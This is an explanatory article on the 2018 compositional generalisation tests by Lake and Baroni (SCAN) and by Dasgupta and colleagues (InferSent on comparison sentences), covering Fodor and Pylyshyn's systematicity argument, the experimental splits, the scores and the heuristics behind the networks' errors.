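# The 2018 tests of compositional generalisation by Lake and Baroni and by Dasgupta et al., and the dispute over what they showed

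## What is systematic generalisation, and how can a network be tested for it?

Compositional generalisation, which many researchers call systematic generalisation, is the ability to handle a new combination correctly from knowing its parts and how they combine. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Philosophers and linguists regard this ability as basic to human language, and since the 1980s they have argued about whether artificial neural networks share it. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns a task from examples, through repeated small adjustments to those strengths, without being given the task's rules.

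In 2018 two groups built data sets to test whether the networks of the time generalised systematically. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn written commands into sequences of actions. They asked, for example, whether a network that had learned to carry out "run", "run twice" and "jump" could also carry out "jump twice". Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested a network that judges how two sentences relate on pairs such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man" and "the man is more cheerful than the woman". Both sentences contain the same words, so the network must use word order to recognise that the second contradicts the first.

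Both groups reported failures, and researchers have disputed what the results of such tests mean ever since. Some doubt that passing shows a network has learned a rule, because statistical shortcuts can produce the same answers. Others think a network that fails may still be able to generalise systematically, because its training data may not have favoured the rule over other solutions.

### Compositionality and systematicity

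Compositionality is primarily a claim about languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines it as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Taken alone, this principle constrains languages little. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a language in which every sentence was a single indivisible part with its own meaning would satisfy it. The principle also doesn't specify what would make a speaker or a network compositional.

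Systematicity is the claim that a speaker who can handle one combination of words can handle its variants. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this ability with learning from a phrase book. A traveller who memorises phrases can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. No native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John.

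Systematicity is usually explained by compositionality. A speaker who knows "John", "loves" and "the girl", and the rule that joins them, has everything needed to understand the reversed sentence, "the girl loves John". This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science restates systematicity in terms of similarity, without mentioning rules: if you know what "the kitten sleeps" means, and you know that "kitten" and "puppy" are related in the relevant ways, you know what "the puppy sleeps" means. The learner must still have found out somehow that the two words are of the same kind, and this requirement causes much of the trouble with "jump".

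Human systematicity also has limits. In a possible example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not all understand "within a watch" and "without an hour". Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves made an exception for idioms, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does little to help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket".

A network might translate millions of unfamiliar sentences well and still not be systematic. Linguists use the word productivity for the capacity to form and understand an open-ended range of new expressions, and Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, notes that productivity does not require systematic rules. People extend concepts to new cases by resemblance to familiar ones, a process probably too fuzzy for rules to describe. One can even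 imagine a language whose speakers coin new expressions by blending old ones inconsistently. Good everyday performance therefore did not settle whether networks were systematic, and special tests seemed necessary.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote when connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, was spreading quickly through psychology. They contrasted it with what they called the Classical view, on which thoughts have parts and a grammar, as sentences do, and mental processes operate on that structure. On their reading, the units that stand for thoughts in connectionist models have no internal grammar. A researcher may label one node "P and Q" and another "P and Q and R", but the labels only help the reader, and within the network the two nodes have no part in common.

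Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The Classical view predicts this, because it holds that the two thoughts consist of the same parts combined by the same rule, so a mind capable of one is capable of the other. On the connectionist view, a network can have a node for one thought without having a node for the other. One could just as well build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Since we do not find minds with gaps like these, they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might still be the hardware on which a Classical system runs.

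Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that systematicity is compatible with a connectionist design, though readers often remember them as claiming that networks cannot be systematic. An engineer, they observed, could include a node for *aRb* ("a stands in relation R to b") only where there is also a node for *bRa*. Their complaint was that nothing in the design enforces this policy. They argued that a connectionist who simply stipulates that all real minds are systematic still has to name the mechanism that makes them so, and that the only known mechanism was Classical architecture. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to the Classical view.

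Many of the replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews in its entry on connectionism, concerned the word "guarantee". Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument would also rule out systematicity in networks that implement a Classical system, and the brain is a network. Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley argued in 1997 that Classical designs give no guarantee either, because one can write symbolic rules that cover "John loves Mary" and miss "Mary loves John". Others tried to build networks that met the challenge. Hadley had sorted the possible successes by strength. A weak one handles new word sequences, a strong one handles "Mary loves John" even though "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training, and the strongest also gets the meaning right. *On being systematically connectionist* (Niklasson and van Gelder, 1994) reported a strong success, which Hadley thought borderline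 at best. According to the encyclopedia, nobody had produced a network that learned complex meanings and extended them to a full range of truly new inputs.

The 2018 experiments by Lake and Baroni and by Dasgupta et al. tested what a network of standard design learns from a given set of examples, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked what a design guarantees. The results therefore bear only indirectly on the older argument. A network that learns to be systematic does not refute it, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for such networks. A network that fails has the kind of gap they expected, but its failure does not show that every network must have one.

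### The networks and their tasks

Researchers who train a network divide their examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it handles examples it hasn't trained on. This division is called a split. It is usually random, so the two sets differ only by chance.

A network works on numbers, so it represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that changes during training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. The crudest way to make an embedding for a whole sentence is to average the embeddings of its words. This gives a bag-of-words model, which records which words a sentence contains but loses their order. Such a model gives the two sentences about the cheerful woman and the cheerful man the same embedding.

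A recurrent network preserves information about word order. It reads one word at a time, and its state after each word depends on that word and on its previous state, so information about the start of the sentence can persist to the end. In the simplest version, that information fades. Two improved versions, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, which are learned controls on how much each unit takes in from the new word and how much it keeps of what it already holds.

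Lake and Baroni's task needs two such networks in a chain, called a sequence-to-sequence model. The first, the encoder, reads "jump twice" word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. The second, the decoder, starts from that list and writes out the actions one by one: JUMP, JUMP, then a stop signal. Many sequence-to-sequence models also have attention. They store the encoder's state after every word, not just the last, and at each step of writing the decoder weighs how much to draw from each stored state. The transformer, a later design, drops recurrence and uses attention alone to relate the words of a text to one another.

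Dasgupta and colleagues worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The possible labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is "the woman is more cheerful than the man", then "the man is less cheerful than the woman" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "The man is more cheerful than the woman" is a contradiction, because it cannot be true if the premise is. "The woman is a doctor" is neutral, because the premise leaves it open. The network they tested, InferSent, turns sentences into embeddings with a recurrent network, and a classifier picks the label.

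### Telling a rule from a heuristic

A heuristic, or shortcut, is a simple cue that often gives the right answer in the training data without following the rule that makes it right. Heuristics make networks hard to test because a rule and a heuristic can agree on every training example. For example, an invented language might have five training commands: "run" (RUN), "run twice" (RUN RUN), "walk" (WALK), "walk twice" (WALK WALK) and "jump" (JUMP). At least three strategies reproduce all five outputs, and they differ only on commands outside the list.

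| Strategy | Five training commands | "jump twice" | "jump twice twice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: do whatever stands before "twice" two times | all correct | JUMP JUMP | JUMP JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| Phrase book: look up the whole command in a stored list | all correct | no answer | no answer |
| Heuristic: do the first word's action once for every word in the command | all correct | JUMP JUMP | JUMP JUMP JUMP |

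Training accuracy cannot distinguish these strategies. A network using the phrase book fails on "jump twice", but one using the word-counting heuristic gets it right. To catch that heuristic, the test needs a command whose number of words differs from its number of actions. A random split seldom supplies such cases, because test examples drawn from the same pool as the training examples can usually be solved with the same shortcuts. So the experimenter has to choose deliberately how the test set differs from the training set, and include cases where the rule and the suspected heuristic give different answers.

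This also explains why passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks, since a pass rules out only the heuristics that would fail that test. Dasgupta and colleagues found this problem in their own data. A network that had learned only to treat a change in word order as evidence against entailment could still separate entailments from contradictions on pairs of comparisons that either match exactly or swap the two people. Its answers would look the same as those of full compositional reasoning. Hupkes and colleagues add that any model that can handle sequences it has never seen must have found some way of recombining parts, so the useful question is whether its parts and rules are the ones we believe underlie the data.

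A failure is ambiguous for a different reason. Hupkes and colleagues observe that a network trained on natural language may do badly because the data lack signal, not because the model is incapable. The same can happen in a tidy artificial language. The five commands also fit the hypothesis that "jump" is a different sort of word, one that never combines with "twice". Baroni later conceded that a learner who meets "jump" only on its own in SCAN, the data set he and Lake had built from such commands, could reasonably reach that conclusion and refuse to generalise.

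Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their result could be read as a trivial confirmation of a basic principle of statistical learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They replied that how far the two sets differ depends on how the learner represents them. A learner that has extracted the rule translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*) can substitute any command for *x*. Once it knows what "jump" means, "jump twice" is another instance of a familiar pattern, and the test set hardly differs from the training set except in surface statistics such as word frequency. They suspected that people would have no difficulty with the test, but in 2018 they had tested only networks. The dispute over the networks' failures is therefore largely about what a learner should infer from data that fit a rule perfectly but don't require it.

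## What did Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments find?

Lake and Baroni wanted to choose which evidence for a rule a network would see and which cases to hold back, so they needed examples whose rules they knew completely. The rules of everyday language are not fully known, so they wrote a miniature language. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*, the first version of the 2018 paper, presented it as a simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks, an earlier set of exercises, and named it SCAN after that description. The commands are close to English, and each has exactly one correct answer.

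### The SCAN language

SCAN commands use 13 words. Five are verbs ("walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn"), six modify a verb ("left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice" and "thrice"), and two join commands ("and" and "after"). The answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A primitive is a basic word that other words modify, such as "jump" or "walk". "Turn left" also counts as a primitive command because it stands for the single action LTURN.

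A short list of rules defines the meaning of every command. In the table, *u* stands for "walk", "look", "run" or "jump", and *x* and *y* stand for longer phrases. Commands with "right" work the same way, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Command | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *u* left | a left turn, then *u* | "jump left": LTURN JUMP |
| *u* opposite left | two left turns, then *u* | "jump opposite left": LTURN LTURN JUMP |
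| *u* around left | a left turn and *u*, four times over | "jump around left": LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| turn opposite left, turn around left | two left turns, four left turns | "turn opposite left": LTURN LTURN |
| *x* twice, *x* thrice | *x* two times, *x* three times | "jump thrice": JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| *x* and *y* | *x*, then *y* | "jump and run": JUMP RUN |
| *x* after *y* | *y*, then *x* | "jump after run": RUN JUMP |

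To work out "jump around left after walk twice", a learner splits the command at "after" and puts the actions for the second part first. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK, and "jump around left" gives a left turn and a jump, repeated four times. The full answer is WALK WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

The same rules generate 20,910 commands. Each of the four action verbs can stand alone or combine with "left" or "right" in three ways (directly, with "opposite" or with "around"), which makes seven phrases per verb. "Turn" always needs a direction, so it makes only six, for a total of 34 phrases. Each phrase can occur alone, with "twice" or with "thrice", which gives 102 simple commands. "And" and "after" can each join any two simple commands, which adds 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 longer ones. Commands have at most nine words, but the answers range from one action to 48.

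### The networks and their training

Lake and Baroni used sequence-to-sequence models with recurrent encoders and decoders, the dominant design in machine translation at the time. They varied five settings: the type of recurrent unit (simple, LSTM or GRU), whether the model had attention, the number of layers (one or two), the number of units per layer (25, 50, 100, 200 or 400), and the dropout rate (0, 0.1 or 0.5). Dropout switches off a random share of units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The researchers trained each of the 180 resulting configurations five times per experiment, starting from different random connection strengths.

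The network trained for 100,000 steps. At each step it read one command and produced a sequence of actions, and the training algorithm adjusted the encoder and decoder together to bring that sequence closer to the correct one. Half of the time the decoder continued from the correct previous action instead of its own, so that one early mistake would not spoil the rest of the sequence. An answer counted as correct only if every action matched, so random guessing would score practically zero.

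An LSTM with two layers of 200 units, dropout of 0.5 and no attention did best across the experiments. Lake and Baroni call it the overall-best network, and also report whichever configuration scored highest on each split. The table gives both sets of scores, averaged over five runs. The set sizes come from TensorFlow's *scan*, Google's catalogue entry for the data, and exclude repeated copies of a command.

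| Split | Different training commands | Test commands | Highest score | Overall-best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | 19,702 | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Jump | 13,204 | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The highest scores slightly overstate the networks' performance, because each is the best of 180 configurations, picked by their results on that same test. The low scores do not reflect poor training, since the overall-best network got more than 99.5% of its training commands right in each of these experiments, and the top scorers got at least 95%.

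### New commands at random

The first experiment assigned commands to the test set at random. A typical test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". This command did not appear in training, but "jump opposite right" and "walk around right thrice" each appeared there 83 times, joined to other phrases. LSTMs and GRUs reached nearly perfect scores with little or no help from attention. Simple recurrent networks averaged 59.7% with attention, but without it the best of them scored below 1.5%, even on the training commands.

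Lake and Baroni then reduced the training set to test how many examples the networks needed. Trained on 1% of all commands, about 210, the overall-best network got about 5% of new commands right. With 2% it got about 54% right, and with 4%, about 840 commands, it got about 93% right. A network that had only stored whole commands would have scored zero, so these results are clear evidence of generalisation from sparse data.

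This generalisation was modest, however. Nearly every SCAN command consists of two simple commands, so a random sample of 418 commands (2%) contains more than 800 simple ones, about eight copies of each of the 102. Lake and Baroni confirmed that every simple command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer command, also occurred in that small training set, and that only one was missing from the 1% sample. A learner could pass by memorising the 102 simple commands and how "and" and "after" order them, even if it never learned that "twice" means the same in "run twice" as in "walk twice". Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale, because even a small training sample probably shows every word in every position it can fill.

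### Longer sequences of actions

The length split trains the network on all commands that need up to 22 actions and tests it on the rest, which need 24 to 48. One test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", takes 25 actions. The network had been trained on both halves in other commands, but never on such a long sequence of actions.

The best network here was a GRU with attention and a single layer of 50 units, much smaller than the winner on the random split. Its 20.8% accuracy overstates how well networks handled longer answers, because the successes came almost entirely from the shortest answers in the test set. The overall-best network got only some commands of eight or nine words right and none of the shorter ones, such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words but needs 24 actions. In training, every answer of 20 or more actions had belonged to a command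 of eight or nine words, so the network succeeded only where the test most resembled its training.

A network might fail this test only because it stops too soon. To check, Lake and Baroni made the decoder reach the correct length by taking its second choice of action whenever it tried to stop early. The overall-best network's accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. The small GRU's rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, with accuracy declining from 95.8% on answers of 24 actions to 22.8% on answers of 48. Early stopping was therefore part of the problem, a large part for the GRU, but the networks also chose wrong actions.

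Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, later traced some of those wrong actions to the stop signal. An LSTM trained to predict where answers end settles into a fixed state once it predicts the end. If forced to continue, it tends to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. When the researchers ended the answers at the correct length, LSTMs trained without a stop signal reached 61% on the length split, compared with 18% for LSTMs trained with one.

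They also pointed out that the length split withholds certain word combinations from training, as well as long answers. A phrase such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no training command can contain one, but about 80% of the test commands do. Most of the test therefore requires the network to combine "around" and "thrice" with an action verb, a combination absent from training, and to produce a longer answer. A learner that knew the rules for both words would still succeed, so the low scores show that the networks had not learned those rules in a general form, but the scores are a poor measure of difficulty with length alone.

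### "Turn left" and "jump"

The third experiment comes closest to the thought experiments of Fodor and his colleagues. Lake and Baroni trained the network on one primitive command in isolation and on all the commands that did not contain it, then tested it on every longer command that did. In the jump split, the network trained on "jump", "run", "run twice", "walk opposite left and run twice" and thousands of other commands, and had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated primitive until it made up about a tenth of all training examples, so the network had plenty of practice with the word itself.

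Lake and Baroni ran the experiment twice, once with "turn left" and once with "jump". They didn't need to test the other commands, because "walk", "run" and "look" behave exactly like "jump" in the language, and "turn right" mirrors "turn left".

With "turn left", many configurations carried over what they had learned about the modifiers, and the best averaged 90.3% accuracy. With "jump", the best of 180 configurations averaged only 1.2%. Lake and Baroni examined one typical run of the overall-best network and found two correct answers among the 7,706 test commands: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a plain jump, which the network had practised, and continue with a familiar phrase. When Bastings, Baroni and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) and stopped training at a better moment, their best network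 still reached only 12.5%.

### Why one primitive succeeded and the other failed

Lake and Baroni explained the gap between the "turn left" and "jump" splits by the outputs the network had seen in training. The phrase "turn left" occurred only alone in training, but its action, LTURN, also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left and jump left" (LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP). By a count from the grammar, LTURN appears in the answers to 13,146 of the 19,701 other training commands in the "turn left" split. The decoder was therefore often trained to produce LTURN before, after and between other actions. In the "jump" split, JUMP appears only in the answer to the command "jump", so the decoder was never trained to produce it next to another action.

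The explanation fits both results but does not identify which part of the network was at fault. Lake and Baroni's analysis of the encoder suggested that the problem arose before the network produced any actions. They compared the encoder's embedding of a whole command with its embeddings of the training commands, using the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The training commands nearest to "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), as one would hope. The nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, followed by "walk" (0.13) and "turn right" (0.12).

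The same isolation affected longer commands. "Run twice" lay close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19, and its other neighbours looked arbitrary. The network had learned what "twice" does to commands in one region of its internal space, and "jump" lay outside that region. In the random split, where "jump" occurred in as many contexts as the other verbs, its embedding had neighbours similar to those of "run", so neither the word nor the encoder's design was in itself the problem. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues later found, in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), that when the training data contain many more verbs, the embedding of "jump" moves closer to those of the other verbs and scores on the test rise.

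Lake and Baroni also tested whether the network simply lacked evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". They retrained the configuration that had done best on the jump split, adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32.

The 2017 version of the paper used the overall-best network, which needed more added commands before its accuracy rose. It scored 0.1% with one or two added commands, 4.1% with four and 15.3% with eight. It then caught up, reaching 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32.

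Thirty-two commands are about 0.4% of all the longer "jump" commands, so the network generalised from a very small sample to thousands of new cases. Yet a person who knows the rule for "twice" should need at most one example to see that "jump" obeys it, and the overall-best network still scored zero with one example. Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise as a sign that the network was not following rules, since they expected a rule-following learner to generalise completely or not at all. Averages over five runs are weak support for that reading, because a middling average could come from five networks that each learned half of the cases, or from a few that learned nearly all of them and others that learned almost none.

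### The 45 errors

In a test where the network had done well, Lake and Baroni found better evidence that it was not following rules. They examined the "turn left" run with median accuracy for the overall-best network, which made 45 errors on the 1,208 test commands. All 45 errors were on commands that join two phrases, one of which was either plain "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases), rather than falling at random or mostly on the longest commands, as one would expect.

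This is odd because the network could carry out both phrases. It had learned "turn left" in training, and in the test it got "turn left thrice" right when that was the whole command. It even got "turn left thrice and turn left" right, which contains both. It failed on "jump right and turn left", although it correctly answered the harder "jump right and turn left twice". The network missed only about one in eighteen of the 406 SCAN commands that join plain "turn left" to something else.

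Lake and Baroni argued that a person who understood "turn left" and "and" would not make such mistakes, and it is hard to state any rule that would produce them. The network seems to have learned many overlapping patterns that together cover almost all cases but leave unexpected gaps. The comparison with people was still an assumption, and the errors come from a single run.

The scores also varied between runs that used the same data and network design and differed only in their random starting point. The median run got 96% right and the five runs averaged 90.0%, so the two weakest must have averaged about 80% or less.

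### The word "daxy"

The last experiment tested whether the trouble with "jump" was specific to a toy language. Lake and Baroni trained a sequence-to-sequence model to translate English sentences of at most nine words into French. The sentences all began with phrases such as "I am", "he is" or "they are". The training set had 10,000 sentence pairs and the test set 1,180. The model reached a respectable 28.6 on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

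They then trained a fresh network on the same pairs plus 1,000 copies of one new sentence, "I am daxy", with the translation "je suis daxiste". The invented word "daxy" appeared in no other training sentence. They tested the network on eight new sentences: "you are daxy", "he is daxy", "I am not daxy", "you are not daxy", "he is not daxy", "I am very daxy", "you are very daxy" and "he is very daxy". It translated only "he is daxy" correctly.

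Each frame had occurred in training with an average of 22 different adjectives or other predicates. The researchers also put the ordinary word "tired" into the same eight frames, and the network translated all eight sentences correctly, although only one had been in its training data. But "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions in training, compared with one for "daxy". As with "run" and "jump", what the network had learned about "not" and "very" extended to a word trained in many constructions but not to a word trained in only one.

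Lake and Baroni described their translation experiment as a proof of concept, and it was little more than that, since it involved one invented word, eight sentences and a small translation system. The result was also fragile. When Bastings and colleagues reran the experiment, their system translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly from English to French.

### What Lake and Baroni concluded

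Lake and Baroni concluded that recurrent networks generalise well when new commands differ little from the training commands, because the networks can recombine familiar pieces, but fail badly when the difference is systematic, for example when a whole class of commands is missing from training.

Lake and Baroni stressed that the success on the random split was a positive result. Networks with no built-in rules had learned from a small part of the command space to handle most of the rest. This also helped to explain why such networks could translate so well. Nearly every sentence in a real text is new, but most consist of material that appeared in similar contexts during training.

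Lake and Baroni held that the training data contained enough evidence for the right generalisation. Every modifier and conjunction in the length split's test set had occurred in training. In the jump split, thousands of training commands showed what "twice" and "around left" do to a verb. Those commands show how the modifiers work, but they do not settle what kind of word "jump" is, as Baroni later conceded. The claim is strongest for the length split, where the network had seen every verb in many contexts, but even there it is complicated by the absence of the combination of "around" and "thrice" from training.

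Lake and Baroni argued that systematicity matters even if neural networks translate well without it, because it makes learning extremely efficient. A network that lacks it, they said, may have to see a word like "daxy" in many constructions before it can use the word freely. They suggested that this was one reason why neural networks need such large training sets. Their experiments make the suggestion plausible but don't test it directly, because they had no systematic network to compare with the others on how much training data it needed.

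Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks that started from random connections and learned only the task, which was normal practice in 2018. A year later, Baroni reported that a convolutional network, which has no recurrence and relies heavily on attention, had reached 69.2% on the jump split. Its errors were just as unsystematic, though. It could carry out "jump left after walk", for example, but not "jump left after run". A more modern design does not solve the problem by itself. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on the jump split still scored zero.

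Lake and Baroni expected progress to come from networks with more structured internal representations. They singled out networks with an external memory, a separate store the network can write to and read from, because these had already learned algorithm-like procedures from examples and had handled longer sequences better than ordinary recurrent networks. The 2018 version also cites work on networks that carry out small programs and on learning to learn, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly.

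## What did Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison sentences find?

Dasgupta and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences whose relation depends on word order, and used them to test a network design that did well on ordinary English. They then searched the training data for the causes of its mistakes. Other researchers had collected that data, whereas Lake and Baroni wrote both the training and the test commands for their networks. Their fullest account is *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the 2018 paper.

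### InferSent and the captions it learned from

Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) introduced InferSent in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. They wanted a sentence embedding that would work for many tasks, from judging the tone of film reviews to matching captions with images, and they compared seven designs. The best one uses two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, so the state at each word reflects the words on both sides of it. For each position in these states, the network keeps the highest value that any word produced. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers, whatever the length of the sentence.

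InferSent takes in words as GloVe embeddings, lists of 300 numbers precomputed from a huge collection of web text, so it starts with a good deal of information about individual words but has to learn how they combine. It encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. A classifier then receives only the two sentence embeddings and their differences and products at each position. If "the woman is more cheerful than the man" and the reversed sentence have nearly the same embedding, the classifier has little chance of telling them apart.

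The training examples came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote it, as Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became an entailed, a neutral and a contradicting hypothesis. This produced 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training, with the three labels almost equally common.

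SNLI's labels are reliable. Four more workers judged each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five judgments agreed. But the workers had to invent a true, a possible and a false caption over and over, and they developed writing habits that make the labels easier to guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs, while always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. Words such as "outdoors" and "animal" signalled entailment, and the workers may have picked them up from the example in their instructions.

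Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading networks on only the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The networks' scores fell from 85–87% on the whole test set to 69–73% on these pairs. InferSent was not among the three, but its score on the whole SNLI test set was similar. Conneau and colleagues reported 84.5%, and Dasgupta and colleagues, who trained their own copy by the same procedure, reached 84.84%.

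### The Comparisons data set

Dasgupta and colleagues chose comparisons because word order matters in them and a program can generate thousands from a few patterns. Their data set, Comparisons, has three types of sentence pair, with 14,670 pairs of each. The table shows the hypotheses paired with the premise "the woman is more cheerful than the man".

| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicting hypothesis |
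|---|---|---|
| Same | the woman is more cheerful than the man | the man is more cheerful than the woman |
| More-less | the man is less cheerful than the woman | the woman is less cheerful than the man |
| Not | the man is not more cheerful than the woman | the woman is not more cheerful than the man |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words, and only their order determines which one the premise entails. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are contradictions, with no neutral pairs.

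The researchers also kept the vocabulary close to SNLI's. Only a few words, such as "more", "less", "than" and "not", were much more frequent than in SNLI, and all of them occur there. Unfamiliar words therefore could not explain a poor score, but an unfamiliar construction still could, because the researchers matched only individual words and photo captions are unlikely to compare how cheerful two people are.

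### Why a bag-of-words model cannot pass 50%

For comparison, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a classifier on bag-of-words embeddings made from the GloVe lists. The two hypotheses in any row of the table have the same embedding and the same premise, so the classifier receives identical input for both pairs and must give them the same label. One pair is an entailment and the other a contradiction, so at most one label can be right, which limits the classifier's accuracy to 50%.

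The bag-of-words model can score below 50% because there are three labels, and answering "neutral" is wrong for both pairs. Its accuracy is therefore (1 − *n*)/2, where *n* is the share of pairs it calls neutral. It scored 50.0% on the *same* type, 48.98% on the *not* type and 30.24% on the *more-less* type. By this formula, it must have answered "neutral" on about 2% of the *not* pairs and about 40% of the *more-less* pairs.

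The low score matters because researchers often took any result above a bag-of-words baseline as proof that a network uses word order. On the more-less type, a network that always answered "contradiction" would beat the baseline by 20 points. On SNLI, Dasgupta and colleagues' bag-of-words model reached 53.99%, about 31 points below InferSent, but Bowman and colleagues had already reached 75.3% in 2015 with a model that added up word embeddings. Their model adjusted the embeddings during training and passed them through an extra layer, so it made better use of the words while still ignoring their order. Against that stronger baseline, InferSent's advantage shrinks by about two thirds.

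### InferSent's scores and its mistakes

The 50% limit does not apply to InferSent, because it can represent word order. Yet it correctly classified only 50.37% of the "same" pairs, 50.35% of the "more-less" pairs and 45.24% of the "not" pairs, about what a model that ignores word order could reach.

Dasgupta and colleagues did not test people on these sentences. They took it as obvious that an adult who isn't under time pressure can see that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X, whatever X, Y and Z are. This assumption is easier to accept without an experiment than Lake and Baroni's similar one about "jump", because English speakers already know what "more" and "less" mean.

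InferSent's answers were far from random, even though its scores were near 50%. It labelled almost all same-type pairs as entailments, including those in which the two people had changed places, and almost all more-less pairs as contradictions, including those in which the second sentence restates the first in reverse. Either policy gets half of the pairs right. On the not type, InferSent also preferred "contradiction", though less consistently.

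InferSent was slightly sensitive to word order. A model that ignored word order would treat the true entailments and the true contradictions of each type identically, but InferSent treated them a little differently. Dasgupta and colleagues left the cause of this small effect to later work. Other models also handled word order poorly. Bowman and colleagues had noticed in 2015 that all their models, including an LSTM, classified a caption about a man being bitten by a German shepherd as entailing "A man bit a dog".

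### Three heuristics and the statistics behind them

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed one heuristic for each error pattern. A large overlap in words makes InferSent unlikely to answer "contradiction". A pair of antonyms split between the sentences, or a negation in only one of them, makes that answer likely. They then asked whether these heuristics would have worked in SNLI. They took this idea from research on human judgment, which calls a heuristic "ecologically valid" if it works in the environment where the learner acquired it.

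The table below shows how often each label occurs among the SNLI pairs with each cue. The neutral figures in the last four rows are 100% minus the sum of the published percentages.

| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The 10,000 with the most word overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| The 1,000 with the most word overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |
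| All with antonyms | 18.0% | 20.8% | 61.2% |
| High-overlap pairs with antonyms | 34.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| All with a negation | 20.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |
| High-overlap pairs with a negation | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60.0% |

The word-overlap figures fit the first heuristic well. Contradictions become rarer as two SNLI sentences share more words, since workers writing a false caption often describe a different scene. For example, one premise has several people trying to climb a ladder in a tree, and the contradicting hypothesis has people watching a ball game. A network that learned to avoid "contradiction" when the words match would gain accuracy on SNLI but miss every contradiction of the "same" type.

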